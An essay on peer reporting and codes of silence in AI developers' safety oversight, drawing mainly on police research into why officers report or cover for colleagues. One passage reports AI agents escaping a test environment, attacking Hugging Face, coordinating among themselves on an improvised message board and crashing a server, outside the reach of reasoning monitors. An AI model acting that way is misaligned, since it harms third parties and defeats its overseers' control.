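# Peer reporting and codes of silence in AI safety oversight

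## What peer reporting is and why AI safety oversight depends on it

Peer reporting means telling someone with authority about unsafe or improper conduct by a colleague or one's own team. Organisations rely on it because people who work side by side see things that executives and inspectors do not. AI developers rely on it too. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, have each published a safety framework, a set of rules for testing and safeguarding dangerous models, but the staff who carry out those rules are often the only people who know whether the company followed them.

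Suppose a developer plans to launch a new model on Thursday. The developer's safety framework requires testing whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. On Tuesday, an engineer notices that a teammate, short of time, has copied in the results from last month's version and marked the test as done. Nobody else has looked at the results. The engineer likes the teammate and thinks the new model is probably fine.

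She has five possible responses. She can stay silent, and the launch goes ahead based on a result from a different model. She can talk to the teammate and get the test run, perhaps by offering to help. This is peer intervention, and it is quick and easy if the teammate takes it well. She can raise the matter with their manager, who can move the launch date but may also have set it. She can file a formal internal report with a compliance office, an anonymous hotline or a designated officer, which should leave a record and make someone responsible for investigating. Or she can report externally to a regulator, a legislator, an outside evaluator or a journalist.

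In practice people combine these, often starting with the teammate and going further only if that fails. The important difference for oversight is who ends up knowing. Speaking privately to the teammate may well be best for Thursday's launch. But if three other teams are also copying old results because the schedule leaves no time for the tests, and each case is handled privately, whoever could change the schedule won't see the pattern. The same can happen when someone goes to the manager, if the manager fixes the problem and tells no one.

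If the engineer makes a formal report, people higher up learn what happened, but she takes some risk. Her teammate may find out, and she may face retaliation, which is harm done to someone because they raised a concern. It ranges from quiet exclusion to dismissal. She may also be wrong. Perhaps a safety lead had approved reusing the old results because the two versions hardly differ. Her report would still be in good faith as long as she reasonably believed it could be true. If a company welcomed only reports that turned out to be correct, it would probably receive few reports.

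### Who oversees safety inside a developer

Safety oversight begins with safety teams, the researchers and engineers who run the tests and write up the results. Companies differ in how they review that work. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in-house experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and launch. They send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that also approves the company's choice of outside reviewers.

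Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the main advisory body is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from several functions. It recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that it had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring. But the committee's members are all part-time, and the campaign found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff.

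Much of what these people see comes to them through the staff below them. A risk report contains test results, but somebody has to add that a result came from an older model, that the team dropped the harder version of a test when time ran out, or that a manager pressured the person who wrote the summary. If nobody does, a part-time board member cannot discover these facts by reading the report more carefully.

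Both companies therefore give employees a role in their plans. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, lists "employee escalation" among the ways a safety incident may come to light, along with automated monitoring, user feedback and notices from regulators or the press. Anthropic shares its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and notes that they will be able to object if the public version leaves out too much.

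Software could take over part of this job. Anthropic plans to log all its critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for, among other things, worrying behaviour by insiders. Such a system would probably catch the copied test result. It would be worse at catching a test that ran as planned but that everyone on the team knew was too easy. Monitoring also works only when it is switched on, and some of the monitoring at OpenAI was not switched on in the summer of 2026.

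On July 21 of that year, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain assembled the sequence of events from public statements. In May, an OpenAI team noticed that AI agents working on separate tasks were talking to each other on an improvised message board, but did not understand what this meant. On June 27, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to one of its evaluations and advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. The monitors that read the models' written reasoning did not cover these evaluations.

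For weeks, then, the board's committee would have had to rely mainly on staff to learn of the warning signs. As of September 2026, it was not public whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures. The public account contains no sign that anyone kept quiet out of loyalty or fear. People also fail to report a fact because they do not see that it matters, and protecting those who report does little to prevent this.

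### The code of silence in policing

A code of silence is an informal norm against reporting fellow group members' misconduct. People associated the phrase with organised crime before they applied it to the police. The earliest dated police example in Barry Popik's word history, *Blue Wall of Silence (Blue Code of Silence)*, comes from August 1972, when the *New York Times* printed extracts from the Knapp Commission's findings.

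Mayor John Lindsay had set up that commission in 1970 to investigate corruption in the New York police, after two officers, Frank Serpico and David Durk, made their allegations public. Its final report described corruption in which a sizable majority of the force took some part, protected by a "code of silence on the part of those who remained honest", as quoted in The Village Voice's *The Knapp Connection* (1973). The two officers had first taken their evidence, in 1967, to an assistant of the mayor and to the city's investigations commissioner. Both officials thought the charges extremely serious, but neither acted. The city made no general inquiry until the *New York Times* published the allegations. The failure therefore lay with the officials who ignored the reports as well as with the officers who stayed silent.

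The Knapp commissioners hoped they had broken the police code of silence for good by persuading corrupt officers to testify in public. Twenty years later, the Mollen Commission's *Commission Report* (1994) found the code intact and defined it as the unwritten rule that an officer never incriminates a fellow officer. In dozens of interviews, officers admitted they would not openly report a colleague as corrupt as Michael Dowd, a policeman who had become a drug dealer, though almost all would silently hope for his arrest.

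Officers had reasons not to report misconduct. One captain, known for disciplining subordinates and reporting corruption, arrived at a new posting to find that someone had burned his locker, and at another posting someone slashed his tyres. A recruit complained to Internal Affairs, the department's own investigators, about an instructor's lewd remarks. Internal Affairs promised her confidentiality but then told her supervisors. Her fellow recruits shunned her within days, and she resigned within a year of starting work.

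The Mollen Commission concluded from such cases that many honest officers kept silent to protect themselves, and that silence often had little to do with tolerating corruption or with misplaced loyalty. Scores of these officers also believed that the department did not want to hear about corruption. The commissioners found some basis for this belief, as a former chief of its anti-corruption bureau testified that the department was "paranoid over bad press". Appealing to conscience will not persuade an officer to speak if he already despises the corrupt colleague and expects to suffer for reporting him.

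Both commissions were looking for corruption in a single city, and they relied heavily on people who had something to tell. Their testimony explains how a code of silence works but doesn't reliably show how common silence is. Later research addresses that question, which is the main reason police work is useful for thinking about AI companies. Since the 1990s criminologists have used scenario surveys, in which officers read invented cases of misconduct and say whether they would report them. Kutnjak Ivković, Cajner Mraović and Borovec (2016) counted 25 countries where researchers had used this approach. One American survey, *Decoding the Code of Silence*, covered 604 officers in 11 agencies. According to the theory behind these surveys, every police agency has some form of the code. The results show that its strength varies a great deal, which suggests that how an agency is run can weaken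 it.

### Where the comparison with the police fails

Police officers usually know that serious misconduct breaks the rules. In the ten-country research that Kutnjak Ivković and colleagues review, the overwhelming majority of officers recognised stealing from a crime scene or falsifying official records as a violation. Officers disagreed only about minor misconduct, such as accepting free meals from shopkeepers or being rude to citizens. Close to 90% of the Australian officers thought the rules forbade such behaviour, compared with 3% of the Thai officers.

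In AI safety, the disagreement extends to the most serious questions. Anthropic concedes in its policy that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. OpenAI relies partly on "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for automating AI research took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

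The copied test result is an easy case. Anthropic's October 2024 review of its first year under its own policy describes harder ones. The company had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do, such as having it reason step by step before answering. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. An engineer who noticed the missing techniques at the time could have called them a breach, a shortcut or a sensible choice in a busy week, and honest colleagues would have disagreed with her. A police officer who sees a partner steal a suspect's cash has no such doubt, so police research probably understates how much uncertainty keeps AI staff quiet.

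The people being reported also differ in rank. The police surveys ask mainly about fellow officers, but executives make the big safety decisions at an AI developer, so an engineer who thinks a launch is reckless is complaining about a superior. Anthropic's policy addresses one such case by requiring that any report about the Responsible Scaling Officer go to at least one board member.

Software engineers also do not depend on each other for physical safety, as police officers do. The Mollen Commission found that the police code of silence often appeared strongest in crime-ridden precincts, where officers most needed each other to stay safe, and that those who broke it feared being left alone on the street in a crisis. If a code of silence exists among engineers, it must have some other basis, such as careers or friendships.

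Finally, AI companies are private employers and decide for themselves much of what outsiders learn. By contrast, two New York mayors could appoint commissions to investigate their own police department, and those commissions held public hearings and published their findings. After the Hugging Face attack, the campaign Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to explain how it had kept the Safety and Security Committee informed as the earlier incidents came to light. The campaign wanted the answer in an annual report that OpenAI would write itself, as its restructuring agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware require.

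## Why police officers do or do not report colleagues

Police officers rarely give useful answers when asked whether they have covered for a colleague, because saying yes would be confessing to misconduct. Scenario surveys avoid this problem by asking about invented officers, so respondents can give their opinions without accusing anyone. The criminologists Carl Klockars and Sanja Kutnjak Ivković wrote the standard questionnaire in 1995, and most research on why officers report each other now uses versions of it.

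### How the scenario survey works

In the first large American study, *The Measurement of Police Integrity*, Klockars, Kutnjak Ivkovich and colleagues (2000) presented 11 invented cases to 3,235 officers in 30 police agencies. The cases range from running an off-duty security business to taking bribes. In all but one, the officer stands to gain personally. The exception involves two officers who punch a car thief after they have him under control.

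In one case, an officer on patrol at two in the morning finds a car stuck in a ditch. The driver is a fellow police officer who is unhurt but obviously drunk. The patrolman drives him home and reports neither the accident nor the offence. Respondents must judge the patrolman, assuming that he has five years' service and a clean record.

They answer seven questions about him: how serious they consider his behaviour, how serious most officers in their agency would consider it, whether it violates official policy, what discipline he should receive, what discipline he would actually receive, whether they would report a colleague who did this, and whether most officers in their agency would. Answers about seriousness and reporting run from 1 to 5, with 5 meaning "very serious" or "definitely yes". The discipline scale runs from 1 (none) to 6 (dismissal), with reprimands, suspension and demotion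 in between.

The table gives the average answers to six of the questions. For comparison, it includes a case in which an officer searching a burgled jewellery shop pockets a watch worth two days' pay and reports that the burglars took it.

| Question | Drives drunk colleague home | Takes watch from burgled shop |
|---|---|---|
| Seriousness, own view (1–5) | 3.03 | 4.95 |
| Seriousness, most colleagues' view (1–5) | 2.86 | 4.88 |
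| Discipline he should receive (1–6) | 2.81 | 5.66 |
| Discipline he would receive (1–6) | 3.21 | 5.57 |
| Would report him (1–5) | 2.34 | 4.54 |
| Most colleagues would report him (1–5) | 2.28 | 4.34 |

Klockars and colleagues infer the code of silence from whether officers say they would report a case themselves. They count a case as covered by the code if more than half of the officers choose 1 or 2, and as not covered if more than half choose 4 or 5. By this rule, the code covers the patrolman but not the thief. The rule describes only majorities, so a large minority may still keep quiet about a case that "officers would report".

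The discipline questions show whether officers think the agency punishes fairly. An officer who believes the patrolman deserves a written reprimand, but expects the agency to suspend him, thinks the discipline is too harsh. More than a fifth of the officers thought so in this case.

Officers might lie on such a form. The researchers promised confidentiality and left out questions about age, race and sex, which could have identified people in a small agency. At the end, they asked respondents whether they had answered honestly. Nearly 98% said they had, but only 84% thought most officers would. The researchers discarded the answers of those who admitted to dishonesty.

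The researchers also deliberately left out details that might make an officer's conduct or motives ambiguous. The survey therefore can't show how often people fail to recognise misconduct, which is a bigger problem in AI safety than in policing.

### How willing officers say they are

Most officers in the 30 agencies would not report the patrolman, the colleague who ran the off-duty business, or one who accepted free meals or holiday gifts. Most believed their agency allowed the off-duty business, so not reporting it hardly counts as silence. A majority would report the other seven cases, which included the punching, a kickback from a repair shop, a bribe and two thefts.

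These averages don't show the large differences between agencies. Klockars and colleagues compared two big municipal departments. Agency 2 had a national reputation for integrity, while a local newspaper had once called Agency 23 the most corrupt police department in the country. Most officers in Agency 2 would report all seven of the more serious cases, but in Agency 23 there was no case that a majority would report, not even the theft of the watch.

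Officers in Agency 23 knew that stealing was wrong, but they were much less willing to report it than officers in Agency 2. In one case, an officer hands in a lost wallet but keeps the cash. On a five-point scale, officers rated the seriousness of this at 4.94 in Agency 2 and 4.55 in Agency 23, and their willingness to report it at 4.74 and 2.95. Teaching officers that theft is serious would therefore do little to increase reporting in a department like Agency 23. Officers in Agency 2 also expected the offender to be dismissed in the four most serious cases, while those in Agency 23 expected dismissal only for the theft of a watch.

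It is unclear how many American departments resemble Agency 23. The researchers studied the 30 agencies they could persuade to take part, none of them in the West or Midwest, and some of those that refused may have feared the results. *Police Attitudes Toward Abuse of Authority* (Weisburd, Greenspan and colleagues, 2000) is a better guide to the country as a whole. It draws on telephone interviews with 925 randomly selected officers from 113 departments, with an overall response rate of about 82%.

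Most officers in the survey rejected the code of silence in principle. Some 83% disagreed that it was an essential part of the mutual trust that good policing needs, and only a quarter thought whistleblowing was not worth it. But 67% said that an officer who reported a colleague was likely to get the cold shoulder, and 52% said it was not unusual for officers to turn a blind eye to improper conduct. In addition, 61% said that officers do not always report serious crimes by colleagues that involve abuse of authority. Because the question said "always", some of them may have had rare exceptions in mind. Even so, the figure is striking given that 93% also said their own department took a very tough stance on misconduct.

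*Decoding the Code of Silence* surveyed 604 officers in the Midwest and on the East Coast in 2013 and 2014, using a second version of the questionnaire with more cases of excessive force. Only 37% of those invited by email took part, and they may well have been more sympathetic to the subject than those who didn't. The code again covered minor misconduct more than serious misconduct. For example, officers were more likely to protect a colleague who insults a driver he has stopped for speeding than one who shoots a fleeing, unarmed man in the back.

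*A comparative study of the police code of silence* (Kutnjak Ivković, 2020) used the same 11 cases to compare officers in Australia, Croatia, South Africa, South Korea and the United States, with samples ranging from 379 in South Korea to 966 in Croatia. The strength of the code differed considerably between the countries. Two national characteristics helped to predict officers' willingness to report: the country's score on the Corruption Perceptions Index, which ranks countries by how corrupt their public sectors appear to be, and the share of its citizens who are not religious.

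That second result deserves little weight because it rests on only five countries, which differ in many other ways that could account for the pattern. Only some of the samples were representative, and some officers answered online while others used paper forms. The predictors about officers and their agencies are more useful because they rest on thousands of answers. Among these, the key predictor was officers' expectations of their peers.

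### Saying and doing

All these figures describe what officers say they would do. In 1991, 23 police officers from two agencies were present when members of the Los Angeles police beat Rodney King, a motorist, with 56 baton blows. Kutnjak Ivković, Haberfeld and Peacock write in *A Comparative Perspective on the Code of Silence and the Related Factors* that none of the 23 reported it. Yet a majority of officers in the 30-agency survey said they would report a colleague for punching a car thief in the stomach a couple of times. The survey came years later and covered different officers, but a questionnaire given to the 23 the day before the beating seems very unlikely to have predicted their silence.

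The same researchers contrast the King case with the murder of George Floyd in 2020, after which the Minneapolis police chief and other officers testified against Derek Chauvin, the officer who killed Floyd. Their testimony broke with custom, but they gave it at a trial, after Floyd's death had become a national scandal. An officer deciding whether to report a partner usually has no video or public outcry to support him.

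*Whistleblowing decisions by police officers*, by Tankebe and Fulzele, cites earlier work by Tankebe that found no correlation between officers' intentions to blow the whistle and their own accounts of having done so. If that holds generally, it is a serious problem for surveys that use hypothetical scenarios. The lack of correlation may partly reflect opportunity, since an officer who would report a theft may never have seen one. Tankebe and Fulzele argue that decisions deserve study even when no action follows. In their survey of 975 officers in the Indian state of Himachal Pradesh, officers could more readily imagine reporting a colleague who planted evidence on a suspect than one who used violence.

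Another approach is to ask officers about misconduct they have already kept quiet about. *Police Code of Silence Facts Revealed* (National Institute of Ethics, 2000) reports accounts from more than 500 American officers who admitted withholding information about a colleague's misconduct. Their reasons included fear that the offender would be disciplined or fired (88 mentions), that they would lose their own jobs (73) or that other officers would blackball them (59). Another 54 said the administration would have done nothing. Officers who volunteer a confession are not a representative sample of those who kept quiet, so the counts are weak evidence of which motive is most common. They do show that fear for oneself is only one motive, and that some officers keep quiet because they think the agency will overreact while others think it won't react at all.

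The surveys are therefore a poor guide to how many officers would report a colleague in a real case. They are a better guide to differences, such as why one officer or agency is more willing to report than another, as long as people exaggerate their willingness to about the same extent everywhere.

### What predicts willingness to report

Some factors matter much more than others. Kutnjak Ivković, Haberfeld and Peacock used logistic regression to estimate each factor's effect on the 604 American officers while holding the others constant. Their most detailed results concern a case in which a man in a bar fight gives a young policewoman a black eye. Her male partner handcuffs the man and, as they lead him to the cells, punches him very hard in the kidneys.

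The results are odds ratios. The odds of reporting are the probability that an officer would report divided by the probability that he would not. An officer with a 10% chance of reporting has odds of one to nine. An odds ratio of 5 multiplies these odds by five, which raises the probability to about 36%. A ratio below 1 lowers the probability.

| Factor | Odds ratio for reporting the beating | Effect in three other cases of abuse |
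|---|---|---|
| Expects colleagues to report | 96 | Raises reporting in all three |
| Is a supervisor | 8.8 | Raises it for verbal abuse only |
| Considers the act serious | 5.3 | Raises it in all three |
| Thinks the discipline too harsh, not fair | 0.14 | Lowers it for verbal abuse and for a sergeant who watches a beating |
| Thinks the discipline too lenient, not fair | No clear effect | Raises it for a fatal shooting only |
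| Knows that the rules forbid it | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Expects severe discipline | No clear effect | No clear effect |

#### Whether colleagues would report

For an officer with a 10% chance of reporting, the first odds ratio in the table, 96, corresponds to a rise to about 91%. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error compatible with values from roughly 39 to 240, but even the low end is far above the odds ratio for every other factor. *Decoding the Code of Silence*, which looked at all 11 cases, also found that expecting colleagues to stay silent was the key factor in officers' reluctance to report.

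There are good reasons to think the figure exaggerates the influence of peers. In the original questionnaire, the question about colleagues comes straight after the one about the respondent's own willingness, and someone who has just ticked "definitely yes" is likely to give a similar answer next. People also tend to assume that others think as they do. An officer who has decided to keep quiet may justify it by telling himself that everyone else would do the same. Any of these tendencies would make the two answers correlate even if colleagues had no influence on officers' decisions.

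The link has appeared in several countries, but the researchers used much the same questionnaire each time, so the same flaw would recur. A convincing test would change what some officers believe about their colleagues and then observe who reports, which none of these surveys did. Expectations probably have some effect, though. Two-thirds of the officers in Weisburd and colleagues' national sample thought that a colleague who reported would be shunned, and an officer who expects to be the only one speaking up has more reason to fear that.

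#### How serious the act seems

Officers are more willing to report misconduct they consider more serious. In the 30-agency survey, the cases fell in almost the same order whether ranked by seriousness or by willingness to report, with the off-duty business at the bottom of both rankings and the stolen watch at the top. A small exception was covering up for the drunk driver, which officers rated as more serious than accepting holiday gifts (3.03 against 2.84) but were no more willing to report.

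Klockars and colleagues take this close match as a sign that officers answered honestly, because faked answers would have been hard to keep consistent. But the answers would also match if respondents formed a single impression of each case and let it influence every answer. *Exploring the viability of an attitudes toward ethical behavior scale* raises a related doubt. Perceived seriousness also strongly predicted reporting in that study, but it may have reflected an officer's general attitude to ethics. If so, persuading officers that one type of misconduct is serious might change their answers about it without making them more willing to report.

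Knowledge of the rules has a less consistent effect. Across all 11 cases, *Decoding the Code of Silence* found less silence among officers who knew the official rules and among those who expected harsher discipline. In the table's four abuse cases, neither factor made a clear difference after the researchers accounted for other factors, including fairness. These factors may matter more for sexual misconduct. *Is the blue wall of silence a fallacy* describes a survey of 382 English officers, who were more likely to say they would report a case if they saw it as a breach of the police Code of Ethics that deserved heavier discipline.

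#### Whether the punishment seems fair

Kutnjak Ivković and Klockars suggested in 1998 three ways officers might respond to discipline when deciding whether to report a colleague. If punishment deters them, they should report more often as it becomes more severe, because keeping quiet is itself an offence. If they do not care what happens to the offender, punishment should make no difference. If they care about justice, they should report most readily when they think the punishment will be fair, and keep quiet when it seems excessive or trivial.

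*Does discipline fairness matter for the police code of silence?* (Ivković, Peacock and Haberfeld, 2016) found that officers who thought the expected discipline too harsh were more likely to stay silent than those who thought it fair. Officers who thought it too lenient were no more likely to stay silent. In the beating case, the odds ratio for excessive harshness is 0.14, which would lower an officer's chance of reporting from 50% to about 12%. The main exception is the fatal shooting, where harshness made no clear difference and officers who thought the discipline too lenient were more likely to report.

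The finding about leniency may not hold everywhere. *A reexamination of the code of silence and disciplinary fairness* (Kang, Kutnjak Ivkovich and Jung, 2022) compared two surveys of South Korean police taken 11 years apart and found mixed results on lenient discipline.

Dismissal seems to be a special case. In a 2018 and 2019 survey of 148 officers in a medium-sized American department, those who expected an offender to lose his job were generally more likely to protect him than those who expected a moderate penalty. The exceptions were stealing from a burglary scene and shooting a suspect in the back, for which officers thought dismissal was appropriate.

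Officers' opinions about the punishment may not be what causes their silence. An officer who sympathises with a colleague who threw a punch will probably think any penalty too harsh and also decline to report him. But the officers who admitted their silence to the National Institute of Ethics gave the offender's likely punishment as a reason, so it did play a part for at least some of them. Harsh penalties may therefore discourage reporting, which matters to any organisation that wants to look tough. An engineer may well tell her manager that a teammate copied old test results if he will only have to rerun the test, but not if he will be fired.

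#### Rank

Supervisors are more willing to report than the officers under them. In Weisburd and colleagues' sample, 7.6% of supervisors agreed that the code of silence was essential to good policing, compared with 20.7% of other officers. Porter, Prenzler and Hine, in *Police integrity in Australia*, also found that willingness to report tended to rise with rank, and recommended spreading senior officers' ethical views through the force. But Ivković and colleagues found that supervisors and line officers answered most alike on the cases they considered most serious.

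These surveys cannot show why rank matters. Promotion may change people's views, or departments may promote people who already hold stricter views. Supervisors also have a duty to deal with misconduct, so they have more to lose by admitting that they would ignore it.

Supervisors look worse in the accounts of real silence. According to the National Institute of Ethics, 73% of the people who pressed officers to keep quiet were leaders of some kind. Upper administrators made up 8% of those who admitted to withholding information, but only about 5% of an average department. Perhaps leaders behave worse than their answers suggest. Or they may have more power to silence people, so that a few bad leaders can do a lot of damage. Either way, an organisation should not assume that a report is safe once it has reached a manager.

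#### Trust in the organisation

Officers who trust their department may be more willing to report some kinds of misconduct but less willing to report others. Researchers usually measure this trust as organisational justice, meaning how fairly employees think the organisation and its managers treat them. In the department with 148 respondents, officers who rated it highly were less likely to stay silent about all three corruption cases, but more likely to stay silent about an officer who failed to report a beating. Across 12 cases, higher ratings went with less silence in six, more silence in four and no difference in two.

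Data from one department are limited for a model with so many factors, so some of these results may be noise. It is also possible that officers who feel well treated become loyal to their colleagues as well as to the department, and that these loyalties conflict when a colleague is in trouble. If so, a company with contented staff shouldn't take their silence as proof that nothing is wrong.

The belief that management will act on a report is a more specific kind of trust. The Mollen Commission and the National Institute of Ethics both met many officers who lacked this belief. The standard scenario survey has no question about it. Its closest question is about what discipline would follow, and officers who expected the agency to be too lenient were mostly no less willing to report than others.

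### Do officers misjudge one another?

If officers decide whether to report based on what they think their colleagues would do, they may stay silent because they misjudge those colleagues. Suppose ten officers on a shift all know that a colleague hits handcuffed suspects. Eight would report him if they thought most of the others would too, but each assumes that only two or three would, so they all wait. After a month of silence, each officer has more reason to think the others don't mind. Psychologists call this shared misjudgment pluralistic ignorance, and it can sustain a norm that few people privately support.

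In the 30-agency study, officers on average said they were more willing to report than most of their colleagues in 10 of the 11 cases. The gap was widest for the punching of a car thief, where officers averaged 3.39 for themselves and 3.07 for their colleagues. Officers were describing each other, so the two averages should have been about the same if everyone had judged accurately and answered candidly. Similarly, most officers in the national sample rejected the code of silence, but most also said that turning a blind eye was not unusual. *Breaking the Code of Silence* reports that in earlier research, few officers openly endorsed the code, but many held attitudes that help to keep it going.

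Vanity would produce the same gap, however. People like to present themselves as more honest than average, and the officers did so when Klockars and colleagues asked who had filled in the form truthfully. They may have judged their colleagues accurately and exaggerated their own willingness to report, in which case there is no hidden majority who would report if encouraged.

In *The code of silence and ethical perceptions*, Porter and Prenzler (2016) studied 845 Australian officers, focusing on the five cases that officers were least likely to report. A substantial minority knew that the behaviour in these cases broke policy but would not report it. Porter and Prenzler expected these non-reporters to excuse themselves by imagining that their colleagues were even less ethical.

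That prediction was wrong. The non-reporters knew that they were less likely to report than their colleagues, but they wrongly believed that their colleagues saw the behaviour as no more serious than they did. The other officers considered it significantly more serious.

These Australian officers already knew that most of their colleagues would report, so a mistaken belief that everyone else stayed silent does not explain why some of them did. They did not know that most of their colleagues thought the behaviour was serious. Telling them this might have had some effect, but Porter and Prenzler did not try it.

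The Australian result does not rule out pluralistic ignorance. Porter and Prenzler's test concerned officers who had already decided not to report. The same police force may also contain would-be reporters who underestimate their allies, like those in the example of the ten officers. Porter, Prenzler and Hine found that Australian officers, too, tended to rate their colleagues' integrity below their own. A manager who wants to correct such beliefs first needs to find out what people get wrong. An anonymous survey that asks staff both what they would do and what they expect of others is a cheap way to start. If it shows that colleagues are unwilling to report, publishing the results could make staff even less willing to do so.

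### Does misconduct spread between colleagues?

Personnel records avoid the main weakness of the surveys because they concern what officers did. Several research groups have used them to study whether officers pick up misconduct from one another. This is a separate question from whether officers report misconduct, but the two are connected because an officer who sees a colleague break a rule and get away with it learns both that the rule is optional and that nobody reported the colleague.

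Peer influence on misconduct is hard to prove because officers in the same unit share a sergeant, a district and a workload, and any of these could lead several of them to misbehave without copying each other. To isolate peer influence, two researchers studied how people's peers changed when officers moved between groups, using data on about 35,000 officers and staff of London's Metropolitan Police from 2011 to 2014. A 10% increase in peers' past misconduct raised an officer's later misconduct by 8%.

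The criminologist Ojmarrh Mitchell, who wrote a commentary on the London research, said in PBS's *Study finds misconduct spreads among police officers like contagion* that the results pointed to a causal relationship, which he called remarkable. Ouellet, Hashimi and colleagues (2019) mapped Chicago officers' links to peers with complaints against them and reached a similar conclusion in *Network exposure and excessive use of force*. They suggest isolating officers who use force improperly until the department has dealt with the problem.

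A study in Dallas did not find that officers were more likely to commit misconduct after working with colleagues whom the department later disciplined for recent misconduct. The researchers used records of more than a million emergency calls in 2013 and 2014 to work out which of 3,475 officers had answered calls together. Each additional call with a colleague who was later disciplined was associated with a 19% lower risk of misconduct, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from no effect. Officers' own disciplinary history and working in very poor neighbourhoods were better predictors of misconduct.

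The London and Dallas results are compatible if the type of contact matters. Officers who meet for half an hour at a traffic accident have less chance to influence each other than those who work in the same group for months. An engineer's team is more like the London groups, so the London result is probably the better guide to an AI company, as far as any police study can be. The Dallas study is also a weaker test because misconduct was rare in its records. Officers committed a recorded offence on only 1,082 of about 2.5 million officer-days, and most of the offences were administrative, such as breaking the rules on sick leave.

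Neither department's records include misconduct that nobody noticed or reported, and this could bias the results in either direction. When an officer with a bad record joins a London team, managers may watch the whole team more closely and catch more misconduct that was already happening. In Dallas, the researchers counted only offences that ended in discipline, so officers who successfully covered for one another would have looked well behaved in the data.

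## Training colleagues to step in before harm is done

A police officer who reports a colleague usually does so after the colleague has broken a rule or hurt someone. Some departments now also train officers to step in earlier, for example when a partner is losing his temper with a driver but has not yet touched the driver. This training grew out of psychology experiments on why people who witness an emergency often do nothing.

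### Why bystanders do nothing

In the 1960s, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had participants overhear a staged seizure. Participants were much more likely to help if they thought nobody else could hear it, and less likely the more witnesses they thought there were. Police instructors still teach this result. Georgetown Law's *2024 Reinforcement Module*, a guide for such instructors, divides the path from seeing a problem to helping into three steps where a witness can get stuck: notice, decide and act.

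Some people don't step in because they never notice that anything is wrong. In a 1973 experiment, trainee priests were much less likely to help a man in need when they were in a hurry, and many said afterwards that they had not seen him. Police officers can overlook even threats to their own safety. In 2017, Daniel Simons and Michael Schlosser had 100 police trainees and 75 experienced officers carry out a practice traffic stop with a gun in plain view on the dashboard. A third of the experienced officers missed the gun, as did an even larger share of the trainees, who were concentrating on the correct procedure.

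Someone who does notice must then decide that something is wrong and that they are responsible for dealing with it. The presence of other people makes both decisions harder. Each witness may hide their concern to avoid embarrassment, then take the others' apparent calm as evidence that nothing is wrong. This is pluralistic ignorance again, but it develops in seconds instead of months. Or everyone may see the problem and assume that someone else, perhaps someone more senior, will handle it, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility.

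The psychologist Ervin Staub showed that what one companion says can strongly affect whether a bystander helps. Each participant sat with a woman who was secretly working for Staub when sounds of distress came from the next room. *Keeping Each Other Safe* (Aronie and Lopez, 2017) reports that about 25% of participants helped when the woman said it was probably another experiment and nothing to do with them. All of them acted when she said that it sounded bad, that she would fetch the person in charge and that the participant should go next door. When she said there was a problem and they should do something, but did not divide up the work, the result fell in between. Naming the problem and giving someone a task therefore both seem to help.

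Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments support the same idea. A researcher told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. In one variation, two actors posing as fellow participants refused to continue, one at 150 volts and the other at 210. About 30% of the real participants quit between the two refusals, and another 30% quit right after the second. Only 10% went on to the maximum of 450 volts.

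The people in these experiments were strangers who would not have to deal with each other afterwards. But a police officer has to keep working with the colleague he corrects, who may outrank him and may one day have to protect his life. Aronie and Lopez add that incidents on the street unfold quickly and that victims of police abuse often seem less sympathetic than surgical patients.

### EPIC in New Orleans

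On July 30, 2005, New Orleans police officer Melvin Williams beat and kicked Raymond Robair, who died of his injuries. Williams was a field training officer, whose job is to teach recruits on patrol. His partner, Matthew Dean Moore, was two months out of the academy and did nothing to stop him. They took Robair to a hospital, where they claimed to have found him under an overpass and did not mention the beating. An expert later testified that doctors would probably have saved Robair if they had known about it. Williams went to prison for 21 years and Moore, who had lied to the FBI, for five.

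After a federal investigation of the department, the city and the US Justice Department agreed in 2012 on a consent decree, a court-enforced reform plan. According to Aronie and Lopez, it was the first such decree to require training in stopping a colleague's misconduct. The resulting programme, Ethical Policing Is Courageous (EPIC), began in 2015.

The officers in the group that designed EPIC at first feared a ploy to make them "rat on one another" and expected the department to discipline anyone who failed to step in. The group therefore decided that EPIC would create no new duties. It would teach intervention as a skill, like using handcuffs, to officers who wanted to do the right thing but did not know how or did not feel safe doing it.

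The group also avoided notorious cases, because most officers could not imagine themselves in one. In EPIC's standard exercise, a visibly frustrated officer walks towards a driver he has stopped. His partner must notice the frustration and take over without alienating him. Instructors then apply the same technique to excessive force.

To protect those involved, the department changed its disciplinary rules. If an officer stops a colleague partway through misconduct, Internal Affairs must treat the intervention as a mitigating factor, which may reduce the colleague's penalty. The officer who steps in can therefore see it as doing the colleague a favour.

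EPIC did not need a new duty to intervene, partly because the law already imposed one. Every federal circuit has held that officers must take reasonable steps to stop a colleague from violating someone's constitutional rights, even if that colleague is their superior. The duty is clearest for excessive force and less settled for unlawful arrests and searches. It applies only when the officer has a realistic chance to act.

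Requiring officers to intervene does not ensure that they will. The Justice Department's COPS Office (2021) points out that Minneapolis already had such a rule when Derek Chauvin killed George Floyd in 2020, and that his colleagues had ample time to step in. Within two weeks of the killing, more than 100 agencies had asked for the New Orleans training.

### What ABLE teaches and requires

Georgetown University's law school and the law firm Sheppard Mullin launched Active Bystandership for Law Enforcement (ABLE), a national version of EPIC, in 2021. Aronie and Lopez led the expansion. More than 400 agencies have adopted ABLE, according to Georgetown University's *Active Bystandership for Law Enforcement (ABLE) Project*.

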